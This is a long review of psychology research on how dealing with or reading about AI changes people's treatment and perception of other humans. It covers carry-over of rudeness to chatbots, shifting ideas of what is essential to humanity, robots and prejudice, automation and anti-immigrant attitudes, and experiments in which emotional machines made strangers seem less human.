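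Guingrich and Graziano give the example of someone who insults a chatbot whenever they are angry. The chatbot stays pleasant, so the person never faces the hurt or retaliation they would get from a human. Over time, they become more likely to lash out at people too. Kind behaviour could carry over in the same way. Someone who feels safe sharing their feelings with a chatbot may become more open with friends.

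There is evidence for the automatic response in step 1. In an experiment by Stein and colleagues with 134 people, participants ascribed more mental capacities to a humanoid robot than to a text chatbot, whether the researchers described its algorithm as simple or complex. In an online study of 469 people by the communication researcher Jaime Banks, participants explained humanlike machines' behaviour in terms of thoughts and beliefs, but these explanations did not correlate with whether they said the machine had a mind. So asking users "Do you think it is conscious?" may miss the automatic response that the theory depends on.

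According to the theory, carry-over will increase as AI becomes more humanlike. Swearing at a vacuum cleaner activates little of a person's schema for human minds, so they practise little that applies to humans, but swearing at a companion with a name, a voice and apparent feelings activates much more of it. With systems in between, people may switch between seeing a mind and seeing a machine, which Guingrich and Graziano suggest could explain why such systems seem eerie. They also cite an experiment by Velez and colleagues in which people helped by a partner in a video game were more generous to a stranger afterward if they believed the partner was human, but not if they believed it was a computer.

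Guingrich and Graziano's theory differs from Kant's argument in a way that matters for testing. Flattery reads Kant as saying that the damage comes from suppressing pity, so a user who feels no pity for a chatbot has nothing to suppress. In Guingrich and Graziano's theory, a user could pick up a bad habit without feeling pity, as long as they responded to the chatbot as a mind. Their theory also allows for good effects, whereas the Kantian argument mainly warns of harm.

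### Does being rude to AI relieve anger?

The rival idea is that people who take out their anger on a machine will have less left for other people. Guingrich and Graziano call this "relief" and the opposite outcome "practice". The designer Michal Luria and colleagues have proposed building objects for the purpose. One is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it, and shakes more violently with each added tool until they all fall out. Luria expects people to get more relief from an object that reacts than from one that doesn't. Sweeney also thinks damaging robots might be a safe way to release anger.

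Guingrich and Graziano reject the idea that abusing chatbots makes people less aggressive, mainly because of research on catharsis, the release of emotion by expressing it. Studies have found that venting anger does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. This is a good reason not to promote abusing chatbots as therapy. It is weaker evidence about ordinary rudeness to an assistant, because someone who snaps at Alexa for playing the wrong song may not be venting deep anger.

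Guingrich and Graziano's evidence for practice is also thin. They say that most of the evidence so far favours it and cite three studies. One is the "bungo" experiment. Another found that users of the companion chatbot Replika gradually adopted its style of language when talking to it, which is little evidence of how they talked to people. In the third and most relevant, Garg and Sengupta followed 18 families with smart speakers for an average of 58 weeks, interviewed them and analysed recordings of them talking to the device. They report that the aggressive tone in which children shouted commands often spread to conversations with friends and family. One parent said that their son shouted when ignored because he expected people to respond to shouting as the speaker did. But small children also shout when ignored in homes without a smart speaker, and the study, as Guingrich and Graziano describe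 it, had no such families for comparison.

### The case for separate contexts

The ideas of practice and relief both assume that how people treat machines affects how they treat other people. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) questions that assumption in response to a controversy that began in 2017, when journalists showed that Siri, Alexa and other assistants, most with female voices, gave coy or submissive replies to sexual insults. Critics feared that this would encourage men to abuse women, and the companies made the assistants more assertive.

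Lima and Morisseau object that nobody outside the companies knows how often users insult assistants, because the companies don't publish the conversations. Researchers have mostly written the insults themselves and recorded the assistants' replies. The meaning of real insults is also unclear. Some users are teasing the machine or testing what it will say, and Amazon offers free add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner for fun. An insult doesn't hurt the assistant, so it does harm only if somebody else suffers from it, for example because the user goes on to treat people worse.

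There is little evidence that conduct toward machines carries over to people, and people may keep the two contexts apart. Lima and Morisseau cite a study by De Angeli and Brahnam in which users insulted a chatbot called Jabberwacky far more often and more aggressively than people insult one another. This suggests that the users followed different rules with the chatbot, and De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that they knew their words were harmless. In a study by Strait and colleagues, people who were abusive toward robots were also more abusive in their tweets in general. Practice on robots could produce that pattern, but so could a generally nasty temperament, which is the explanation Strait and colleagues gave.

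Lima and Morisseau acknowledge two weaknesses in the case for separate contexts. One is that people now talk to one another through interfaces that closely resemble those of AI assistants, which may make the contexts harder to separate. When a shop's chatbot hands a customer over to an employee in the same window, little on the screen marks the change. The children in the "bungo" experiment had much clearer cues, since they could see that the researcher was a person.

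Conduct toward machines may also affect onlookers. If a man insults a female-voiced assistant in front of others, they may take it as a comment on women, or as a sign that such talk is normal. The insult can therefore harm people even if the man never treats anyone differently. This resembles Levy's worry about parents who scream at robots. A study that tests only the person who spoke to the AI would not detect this harm.

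### Evidence that would decide between the views

The three views make different predictions about how people will treat a human after dealing with an AI.

| | Practice | Relief | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rudeness to the AI | Worse | Better | No change |
| After kindness to the AI | Better | Worse, if relief applies to kindness at all | No change |
| With a more humanlike AI | Larger effect | Possibly larger effect | No effect while people keep the two apart |

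Surveys can't establish whether the way people treat AI changes how they treat each other, because people who choose to insult chatbots probably differ from people who don't. Researchers would have to assign people at random to treat an AI rudely, kindly or neutrally, then observe how they treat a real person. They would also have to vary how humanlike the AI seems and whether the person appears in the same chat window or face to face. If rudeness carried over only within the same window, participants might be confusing the person with the AI or continuing in the same tone, rather than showing a lasting change in character.

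In discussing research on violent games, Flattery notes that ethics boards would not let researchers wait for participants to assault someone. But researchers can safely measure whether participants say thank you, help a stranger or share a small payment. They should also ask participants what they think the other person can feel, because their conduct alone does not show this.

A finding of "no change" is convincing only if the study is large enough to detect a small change. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, a study needs about 400 people in each group. It also needs to last long enough to cover repeated behaviour, which is what both the Kantian argument and the theory of practice concern. Lima and Morisseau therefore call for studies that follow users over longer periods, and for data from the companies on what people say to their assistants. Researchers have since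 run experiments on how adults treat the next person after talking to a bot, and a 21-day trial of a companion chatbot. These address the question more directly than the study of 22 children, but most participants were free to be as nice to the AI as they liked, so the studies test the effects of ordinary use better than the effects of cruelty.

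## How thinking about AI changes what people count as human

AI might change how people think about humans even if they never talk to it. Someone who reads that machines now write essays and diagnose diseases may start to wonder what is special about humans. Psychologists have tested this by reminding a random subset of participants of AI or robots and then asking everyone about people, so they can attribute a difference in the answers to the reminder. Some studies asked what is essential to being human, and others asked how participants felt about immigrants or people of another race. But these questions don't measure how much participants believe a particular person can think or feel.

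### The "AI effect"

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was beating the world's best players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people becoming defensive about such news and pointing out what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin suspected that people were changing their criteria for being human so that machines would keep failing to meet them.

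Santoro and Monin based this idea on social identity theory, the view that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinct from others. If another group becomes too similar, people may feel that their own group is losing what sets it apart, which psychologists call distinctiveness threat. They can respond by competing with the other group. They can also decide that different qualities matter, which psychologists call social creativity. For example, students at a school that loses its lead in sport might start to take pride in its music. Santoro and Monin thought that AI might now be the other group and all of humanity the threatened one.

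The researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI shares, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans: having culture, beliefs, desires, a sense of humour, a personality and relationships, being moral and spiritual, and feeling happiness and love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Participants rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

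In the main experiment, about 400 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and about 400 others read one about the remarkable features of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, which Santoro and Monin call the "AI effect". In a later experiment, they found the same effect after only telling participants that AI was improving. They also tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or reacting to any humanlike description of a nonhuman thing. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in total.

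The researchers had also expected people to lower their ratings of the shared attributes, but this did not happen. People who read about AI still thought logic was as essential to being human as the other participants did. So they put more emphasis on the attributes that machines seemed to lack, without dropping the shared ones from their idea of humanity.

### More essential does not mean more common

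Santoro and Monin asked about humanity in general, so this result doesn't show that people become less likely to see one another as lacking love and personality, the qualities that mechanistic dehumanization denies. A person can decide that love is more essential to being human without thinking that their neighbour feels any more of it.

The change could count against some people. Suppose a customer rates an employee 4 out of 7 for warmth and 6 for efficiency. If both qualities matter equally to the customer's idea of a human, the employee's average is 5. If warmth comes to matter three times as much as efficiency, the weighted average is 4.5. The employee now falls further short of the customer's idea of a human, although the customer's ratings have not changed. People who seem reserved or who express emotion in unfamiliar ways would lose most. Santoro and Monin did not test whether people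 actually judge individuals this way.

This also complicates measuring dehumanization. Vaes answered critics of dehumanization research with a method that compares the traits people see in a group with the traits they consider most human. News about AI could change the result by changing which traits people consider most human, even if their view of the group stayed the same.

### Does agency come to matter less?

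Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, looked again for the drop that Santoro and Monin had expected, using three online experiments in China with 920 people in total. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, were still in their infancy, and 80 read nothing.

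All participants then rated seven capacities from the research by Gray and colleagues, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 among those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing, and 5.20 among those who had read about limited robots. Reading about capable robots lowered the rating by d = 0.46 compared with reading nothing, and by d = 0.59 compared with reading about limited robots.

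The second experiment repeated the comparison between the two texts with 350 people and added capacities for experience, such as having desires and emotions. In the third, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour is enough to show that they have agency like ours or that it is not.

| What participants read | Importance of agency | Importance of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: capable robots | 4.85 | 6.12 |
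| Experiment 2: limited robots | 5.27 | 6.19 |
| Experiment 3: robots have humanlike agency | 4.63 | 6.21 |
| Experiment 3: robots lack humanlike agency | 4.84 | 6.16 |

Agency became less important to being human in both experiments (d was roughly 0.5 in the second study and 0.2 in the third). The importance of experience did not detectably change. Xu and colleagues conclude that people protect human distinctiveness by treating agency as less central to humanity.

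The wording of the scale allows a simpler explanation. Participants rated each capacity on a single scale, from more essential to robots to more essential to humans. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans and communicates well may decide that planning is essential to robots too and move their answer toward the robot end, without thinking it any less essential to humans. Santoro and Monin asked only how essential each attribute is to being human, and ratings of logic and language did not fall. The two results are therefore compatible, and the Chinese experiments provide little evidence that people now think less of human agency. Every group's average was also still above the midpoint of 4, so they considered agency more essential to humans than to robots.

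Xu and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. They suggest that the earlier research used abilities that people have long associated with machines, such as computing and detecting sounds, and never considered very important to being human. This may explain part of the difference, but Santoro and Monin's shared list also included logic, language and communication.

### How much of this is threat?

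The explanation from social identity theory holds only if people feel their distinctiveness is at risk. In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues measured this feeling by agreement with three statements, such as "I think the development of robots blurs the boundaries between humans and machines". Agreement averaged 5.10 out of 7 after the text about capable robots and 4.09 after the text about limited ones, a large difference (d = 0.84).

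They then estimated that this feeling, distinctiveness threat, accounted for 0.08 of the 0.42-point drop in agency's importance, or about a fifth. Most of the effect therefore came about in some other way, or through a kind of threat that the three statements missed. Someone could also agree that robots blur boundaries without minding it, so the statements may measure a belief about technology better than they measure a sense of threat.

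The third experiment was meant to show that feeling threatened causes the change. However, its two texts differed on whether robots really have agency, so participants may have changed their answers because they believed the text, without feeling threatened. To separate these explanations, researchers could give everyone the same facts about AI, then reassure half of them about the standing of humans in some unrelated way. If threat is the cause, the reassured group should redefine humanity less.

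*The Janus Face Of AI Anthropomorphism* (Wolf, 2026), a preliminary survey of 306 people, suggests that AI can also threaten users' sense of their own humanness. Humanlike AI was associated with users identifying more with the technology, but also with feeling less human by comparison. Identification went with a stronger intention to keep using the AI, and threat with a weaker one, so the two partly cancelled out. The survey cannot establish that humanlike design causes either feeling. It also concerns how users see themselves, and someone who feels less human next to a chatbot may still think highly of other people.

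### Robots as the outsiders

If AI can act as an outside group, it might also bring humans together. Jackson, Castelo and Gray tested this in six studies with more than 3,000 people in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). They expected differences between groups such as Christians and Muslims to seem smaller next to a robot, since both groups are made of flesh and blood. They call the sense of closeness to all other humans panhumanism.

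In one experiment, 323 people read either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that this was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking jobs reported less anxiety about immigrants and people of other races, religions and sexual orientations, and they objected to fewer of these groups as neighbours. Both differences were small (d = 0.22).

In another study, 599 people rated from 1 to 100 how they felt about having members of the same four groups as, for example, their child's spouse, their doctor or their country's military commander. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for each role, and this half rated the human groups 7.7 points higher than the other half did. This looks like a contrast effect, in which people seem more acceptable when compared with a robot. But participants rated only groups other than their own. If the robot improved their view of their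 own group just as much, they may have been as prejudiced as before.

In the most convincing of the six studies, Jackson and colleagues asked 729 people to imagine being the treasurer of a futuristic community and dividing a $3,000 bonus budget among its members. Participants saw each member's photograph and job, and could give each up to $200. They gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers when the community had only human workers, and $1.29 less when it also had robot workers. The gap for Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could have been due to chance. The money was imaginary, and even the largest gap was under 5% of an equal share. Still, participants judged White and minority workers on the same scale, so a general rise in ratings cannot explain the result.

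The evidence that panhumanism causes the change is weaker. In the fifth study, 583 people wrote about the growing robot workforce, an anxious experience or their breakfast, and then sorted 13 groups into a box that included themselves or a box that didn't. Those who wrote about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced on any of three measures. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the sorting task was so absorbing that it weakened the reminder of robots.

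In the sixth study, 607 people showed how close they felt to humanity by choosing between pairs of overlapping circles. Those who had read about robots felt closer and rated other groups 5.2 points higher. But the text they read included a prompt to consider how they "might feel about other humans" if robots became more common, which came close to revealing what the study was about.

Across the studies, the average effect on warmth and fair treatment was d = 0.26. Jackson and colleagues did not ask how much participants thought anyone could think or feel. A treasurer may give people equal bonuses because they all seem equally human, or because a robot in the group makes race less noticeable. But contrast with machines can also affect how human people seem, as Kim and McGill found when a machine had abilities that no human could have.

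### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers also tended to have more negative attitudes toward immigrants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* reports that the relationship remained after adjusting for political ideology and worry about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work overseas.

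Gamez-Djokic and Waytz propose two reasons why worry about automation is linked to support for restricting immigration. Automation may pose what they call a realistic threat by making jobs and public money seem scarcer, so that immigrants look like competitors. It may also pose a symbolic threat by seeming to undermine a way of life built on hard work and self-reliance, which makes people more protective of their group's values and status. In their studies, both threats helped explain the link.

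They also ran an experiment in which participants decided what percentage of each kind of worker a company should lay off to cut costs. Some participants read that the company would restructure and shrink certain departments, and others read that it would automate many tasks. The automation group chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants.

Jackson and colleagues had also asked 181 people how anxious they were about robots, and those who were more anxious were less prejudiced. The long-running surveys show the opposite relationship, and there are good reasons to trust them more. They include many more people and cover three decades. Also, because some people give high ratings to everything, Jackson and colleagues subtracted each person's average answer from their individual answers before running their main analysis. This adjustment can create a negative relationship by itself, because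 when each person's answers must average zero, a high score for robots leaves less room for high scores elsewhere.

The experiments are harder to rank, because each asked participants to imagine a different situation. In the treasurer game, the robots were colleagues with faces and job titles, everyone already had a basic salary, and nobody could lose their job. In the layoff experiment, the technology was a reason to dismiss people, and participants had to choose whom. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots unite people who see them as a distinct social group, but divide people who see them as just another economic change, like a self-checkout till. People who don't realize that a machine replaced them may also blame immigrants for losing their job.

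The results from the treasurer game and the layoff experiment fit this account, but neither experiment tested it. A direct test would keep the company and the layoffs the same and vary only whether the replacement is a named humanoid robot or a piece of software. Jackson and colleagues also found, in data from 37 countries, that prejudice rose more in those that had automated fastest over 42 years. Rising unemployment explained part of this. Any solidarity that robots create may therefore be too weak to offset the effects of losing work.

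People could see chatbots as members of a group, because they have names and conversational styles, or as software that does part of someone's job, which is how workplaces usually introduce them.

### Has ChatGPT made these results out of date?

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Chatbots now tell jokes, keep up a consistent personality and respond to bad news with what reads like sympathy. Some attributes on the "distinctive" list may therefore no longer belong there. Santoro and Monin ask in their SPSP summary whether people who routinely use these tools still feel threatened by advances in AI.

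Monin told Simmons that constant news about AI was probably already causing the effect on a much larger scale in society. But people may also get used to such news, as they may have got used to desktop computers that give polite feedback. Repeating the experiment would not settle the matter, because participants who read about trees today have probably also seen recent news about AI. The two groups would therefore differ less than they did before ChatGPT, and researchers might find no effect even if AI had already changed everyone's idea of humanity. They would also have to ask people again which attributes AI shares, because the original answers are out of date.

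Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about agency and experience before and after they saw answers from a language model. Afterwards, they rated their own agency and experience higher but considered both less uniquely human. The developmental psychologist who writes online as pilyoung reports that the sample was 133 people with an average age of 40, and that the answers came from ChatGPT.

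People may have rated themselves higher by contrast with ChatGPT, or to defend themselves against an impressive rival. It is more surprising that they came to see experience as less unique to humans than that they did so for agency, since ChatGPT was only answering difficult questions. This suggests that people may not always be able to fall back on feelings as something machines lack. But a quality can become less unique to humans and remain just as essential to being human, as a heart is essential even though dogs have one too. Everyone in the study saw ChatGPT's answers, so there was no comparison group to show how much ratings change when people just answer the same questions twice.

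Pan, Xu and Ward asked more directly about human capacities in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. In late 2024, they surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19, who rated the ability of humans and AI to plan and act on purpose (agency) and to feel (experience). On a scale from 0 to 10, humans averaged 8.4 for agency and 8.7 for experience, while AI averaged 4.6 and 2.7.

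Adolescents who used AI more saw a smaller gap between humans and AI because they rated AI higher. For each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use, they rated AI 0.70 points higher on agency and 0.87 higher on experience. Their ratings of humans did not differ detectably from those of lighter users. This evidence is among the most relevant in this area because participants rated humans and AI separately. But the scale of AI use included things like unlocking a phone with one's face, so it is a poor measure of conversation with chatbots. More than half of the participants also rated human experience at or very close to 10, which left little or no room for higher ratings.

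Two other results in the survey look more worrying. Adolescents who anthropomorphized more, for example by thinking the wind has intentions, rated AI higher and humans lower. This could mean seeing minds everywhere makes the human mind seem less special. It could also reflect how people fill in surveys. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale will rate the wind and AI higher than most people do, and humans lower, whatever they believe.

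Older adolescents also rated humans lower, by 0.30 points for agency and 0.21 points for experience per year of age. They did not use AI more than younger ones, so AI use probably doesn't explain the difference. Pan and colleagues suggest stress and a growing awareness of human limitations, among other causes. Anyone who tracks young people's views over several years could therefore wrongly attribute a decline to chatbots.

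### Seeing people as language models

Santoro and Monin's participants defended the difference between humans and machines. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) argues that people might instead abandon it. He uses the title term for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. For most of history, fluent speech was good evidence of a human mind. Now that machines speak fluently too, people may reason in reverse and conclude from the similarity in speech that humans perhaps think like language models.

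Capraro considers this bad reasoning because two systems can produce similar sentences in very different ways. People also have bodies, needs and obligations, and are responsible for what they say. Some comparisons between people and AI are fair, since humans do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but it is a mistake to treat these similarities as a full account of human thought. Technical vocabulary could encourage this mistake, because someone who often hears about "training data" and "hallucination" may start to use the words for a colleague's upbringing and mistakes.

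Unlike dehumanization, this belief requires no hostility and need not single anyone out, since people can hold it about themselves. It could still affect how much agency they grant one another. If a colleague breaks a promise, people usually ask about the colleague's reasons and expect an apology. Capraro worries that they may do so less if they see the colleague's behaviour as the output of earlier inputs. The belief may spread less among people who believe in a soul, and among nurses, therapists and others whose work constantly involves the body and emotions.

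Capraro presents all of this as hypothesis and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what it does. Researchers could test it fairly easily by asking people how closely human thinking resembles that of a language model, then how much a named person could have chosen to act differently and how much that person can feel. If LLMorphism works as Capraro expects, people who see a stronger resemblance should think the person has less agency. Their ratings of what the person can feel might not change, because a belief about how people produce sentences has no obvious bearing on whether they can be hurt.

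## The 2024 experiments in which emotional machines made people seem less human

Santoro and Monin asked which qualities people consider essential to humanity. Kim and McGill asked a question closer to dehumanization: how human a stranger seems to people who have just seen a machine that appears to have emotions. They ran five main experiments with 1,908 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. They registered their plans for all five in advance and posted the data online. Four of the experiments measured how human people seemed, and in each, participants who had seen an emotional machine with otherwise ordinary abilities rated people as slightly less human.

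### How an example changes a judgment

Kim and McGill based their prediction on the inclusion/exclusion model, which the psychologists Herbert Bless and Norbert Schwarz developed to explain why the same example can raise one judgment and lower another. *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects* (Bless and Schwarz, 2010) proposes that people judge a thing by forming a mental picture of it on the spot, along with a picture of a standard to compare it with. Both pictures contain whatever comes to mind most easily. If people include an example in their picture of the thing, their judgment moves toward the example, which is called assimilation. An example they leave out can become part of the standard and move their judgment the other way, which is called contrast.

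People leave an example out for one of three reasons. They may suspect that it came to mind because of something irrelevant, such as an earlier task in the same experiment. They may think it is unrepresentative of what they are judging. Or using it may break a rule of conversation, for instance by repeating what they have just told the same listener.

Kim and McGill's example of the disgraced politician comes from an experiment that found effects in both directions. Bless and Schwarz (1991), in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, asked 32 German students to rate the trustworthiness of politicians from 1 to 11. Half of them had first named politicians involved in a recent scandal. In their first ratings, these students trusted politicians in general less than the others did (3.4 against 5.0), but trusted three specific politicians from outside the scandal slightly more (5.6 against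 4.9). A disgraced politician belongs to the category of politicians but is not part of another individual, so people judging that individual can only compare the two. Each average came from eight students, and the higher trust in individuals could have been due to chance.

Another experiment, which Bless and Schwarz describe in their 2010 review, kept the examples the same and changed only how people classified them. All participants saw the same list of television shows. Some picked two good shows they considered typical of television, and others picked two bad ones. Those who picked good shows then thought better of television in general. When the researchers asked for atypical shows instead, participants chose the same shows, but those who picked good ones thought worse of television than those who picked bad ones.

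The model also predicts that a more extreme example has more influence, and that any example has less influence when many others come to mind. Bless, Igou and colleagues found in *Reducing context effects by adding context information* that thinking of additional politicians weakened both the assimilation and the contrast caused by an untrustworthy one.

Kim and McGill argue that people can include a robot in their picture of humans if it seems to have a mind, because people regard having a mind as a defining feature of humanity. As evidence that people's judgments of one kind of thing can shift toward another kind, they cite research in which people judged themselves to have the traits of products they owned. People still see less mind in the machine than in humans, so including it lowers their judgment of humans. Kim and McGill predict that if the machine has abilities no human could have,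 people will exclude it, and humans will seem more human by comparison. They expected emotional abilities to matter more than intelligence, because people are already used to machines that calculate and remember.

The model predicts the opposite for individuals. A warm chatbot should make a particular colleague seem more human, even if it makes humans in general seem less so, just as a scandal can improve the reputation of a politician who had no part in it. Bless and Schwarz make an exception for individuals people know little about, because people then rely on what they think of the category. So if the model is right, an anonymous employee in a chat window is at greater risk than a colleague at the next desk of seeming less human.

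### A dancing robot and the workers' lunch

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a short clip of Atlas, a humanoid robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Kim and McGill expected the dancing to suggest emotion. Everyone then read the same description of Atlas as a search-and-rescue robot. In what looked like a separate survey, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they supported three workplace changes. One replaced factory workers' meals with shakes, another housed workers in capsules about the size of a single bed, and the third had warehouse workers wear wristbands that tracked their every movement.

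Support averaged 3.04 among those who had seen the dancing robot and 2.64 among the others (d = 0.38). Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the dancing robot made people less opposed to the changes, but on average they still opposed them. The difference was smallest for the wristband, the most technological of the three changes, and could have been due to chance. This suggests that the overall difference didn't arise just because people who enjoyed the dancing were keener on new technology.

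Participants attributed more mind to the dancing robot (3.29 out of 7) than to the one doing parkour (2.81). But on the items about experience, such as feeling pain and pleasure, even the dancing robot averaged only 1.76. The highest average for experience in any of the five studies was 2.73, so most participants still thought the "emotional" machines could feel little or nothing.

Kim and McGill also tested other explanations. People who feel threatened by a robot may try to regain a sense of power by treating others badly, so the researchers measured participants' desire for power. They asked how advanced the robot seemed and how positively participants felt about humans in general. None of these measures differed detectably between the groups, and controlling for them did not remove the effect. In a pretest with 80 people, reported in the paper's *Methodological Details Appendix*, the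 two clips did not differ detectably in their effect on mood or perceived threat, although with so few people only fairly large differences would have been detectable.

In a similar experiment in the appendix, 202 people read about a smart mirror for home workouts. Some read that the mirror encourages its users, and others that it measures their posture. Those who read about encouragement supported the workplace changes more (2.89 against 2.46). Neither experiment measured how human the workers seemed, so they provide evidence of harsher attitudes but no direct evidence of dehumanization.

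### A robot with X-ray vision

The second experiment was the most demanding test of the model. It used the same two clips with 451 participants, half of whom also read that Atlas could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays and look through thick walls. Participants then rated a random stranger on the eight-item scale that Bastian and colleagues had used for criminals, on which a higher score means more dehumanization.

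| Average dehumanization of a stranger, 1 to 7 | Dancing robot | Parkour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Robot with superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The ordinary dancing robot made the stranger seem less human than the ordinary parkour robot did (d = 0.32). When the dancing robot had superhuman vision, the effect reversed (d = −0.37). This counts against the idea that people look down on humans because machines outperform them. If that were the reason, the more impressive robot should have made the stranger seem even less human. The pattern held after controlling for perceived threat.

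A separate pretest with 308 people found that X-ray vision did not detectably change how much mind Atlas seemed to have. That supports the claim that the effect of X-ray vision had another cause, but Kim and McGill inferred, without asking participants, that they put the superhuman robot in a different category.

The results for the two forms of dehumanization fit the model less well. According to the appendix, the ordinary dancing robot led to reliably more mechanistic dehumanization than the ordinary parkour robot (3.27 against 2.85), but not reliably more animalistic dehumanization. When both robots had superhuman vision, the dancing one led to reliably less animalistic dehumanization (3.12 against 3.56), but its lower mechanistic score (2.78 against 3.02) could have been due to chance. Giving the dancing robot X-ray vision reduced both forms. The model doesn't explain why the two robots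 differed reliably in mechanistic dehumanization when their abilities were ordinary, but in animalistic dehumanization when their abilities were superhuman.

Averaged over both descriptions, the dancing robot and the parkour robot produced the same score, about 3.08. It therefore matters a great deal which description fits the AI people use. A chatbot can console someone who has lost a job and write a ten-page report in under a minute, which no human can do. The experiment does not show whether people would include such a machine in their picture of humans.

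### Machines that seem to feel and machines that seem to think

The third experiment compared emotional ability with intelligence. The 651 participants each read about one of three fictitious AI services. EmpathicMind was a virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions. InsightMind analysed brain scans and medical conversations to help doctors with diagnosis. Mind Pre-check only summarised questionnaires that patients filled in before therapy. Participants rated the service's mind and then a random stranger's humanness.

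| Average rating, 1 to 7 | EmpathicMind | InsightMind | Mind Pre-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency of the AI | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.36 |
| Experience of the AI | 2.13 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| Dehumanization of a stranger | 3.12 | 2.92 | 2.86 |
| Mechanistic items only | 3.13 | 2.84 | 2.77 |

InsightMind seemed to have more agency than Mind Pre-check, but people who read about it did not dehumanize the stranger detectably more. People who read about EmpathicMind dehumanized the stranger more, by 0.26 points compared with Mind Pre-check and 0.20 points compared with InsightMind. This increase was in mechanistic dehumanization. Animalistic dehumanization also rose slightly, from 2.94 with Mind Pre-check to 3.10 with EmpathicMind, but the difference was not statistically reliable. This pattern fits the theory, because a machine that seems to lack feeling should mainly reduce the feeling that people see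 in humans.

However, the services differed in more than emotion. EmpathicMind took over a therapist's conversation with a patient, while the other two prepared information for a doctor. People may have reacted to the idea of a machine replacing someone in an intimate relationship, regardless of what they thought it could feel. A fairer test would compare two virtual therapists, one that recognises emotions and one that follows a fixed programme of exercises.

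Kim and McGill also found that participants who perceived more experience in the AI tended to dehumanize people more, while those who perceived more agency in it tended to dehumanize people less. They regard the agency result as an artefact of separating two related ratings. In this analysis, they also numbered the three services 1, 2 and 3, which treats them as equal steps on a single scale although they differ in kind. The group averages are therefore better evidence than this analysis that emotional ability matters.

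### The gift card and the 20-point gap

In the fourth experiment, 280 people read an article about progress in AI. For half of them, the article ended by describing AI's emotional abilities as "astonishing", and for the others it ended by explaining that AI cannot really feel and makes mistakes about human emotions. All the participants then placed AI and a random stranger on a slider from 0, "pure object with no intelligence at all", to 100, "fully developed, mentally and emotionally mature human".

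| Average position, 0 to 100 | Read that AI is emotional | Read that AI has emotional limits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 77.76 | 83.43 | −5.67 |
| AI | 40.89 | 26.63 | +14.26 |
| Gap between them | 36.87 | 56.80 | −19.93 |

The gap between ratings of people and ratings of AI shrank by 19.93 points, which Kim and McGill treat as direct evidence of assimilation. But 14.26 of those points (72%) came from higher ratings of AI, and the gap would have shrunk by that much even if nobody had changed their view of people. Only the remaining 5.67 points (d = 0.27) came from lower ratings of people, the change that concerns dehumanization.

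Part of that difference may have arisen because the other article raised its readers' ratings of humans. It praised "intrinsic human empathy and intuition" and said that AI cannot feel emotions as people do. No group read a neutral article, so the experiment cannot show whether reading about emotional AI lowered the ratings of people or the praise for human empathy raised them.

The difference could even be due to contrast. After reading that AI responds with "remarkable empathy", a participant may think that the average stranger is not very emotionally mature by comparison. The stranger would then be rated lower because the AI seems better than people at something, rather than because it seems to have less of a mind, as in Kim and McGill's explanation. The robot with X-ray vision does not settle which explanation is right, since it surpassed humans at seeing through walls, not at sympathy.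 Asking whether the stranger can feel pain would help, because a machine's greater empathy gives participants no reason to doubt that. Kim and McGill used a scale with such a question, but only to rate the machines.

Participants then chose between a $25 Amazon gift card and a $25 Costco gift card, which they would receive if they won a draw. Before choosing, they read an article about harsh working conditions at Amazon. Kim and McGill reasoned that people who saw workers as less human would mind these conditions less. About 65% of those who had read about emotional AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. The choice had real consequences, but it was an indirect measure of how people treat workers. An enthusiastic article about AI might also make a technology company more attractive.

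In a smaller version with 127 people, 93% picked the Amazon card after reading about emotional AI and 74% after reading about limited AI, according to the appendix. Another 40 people read only the article about Amazon, and 80% of them picked the card. This suggests that emotional AI raised the figure more than limited AI lowered it, but 40 people are too few to be confident.

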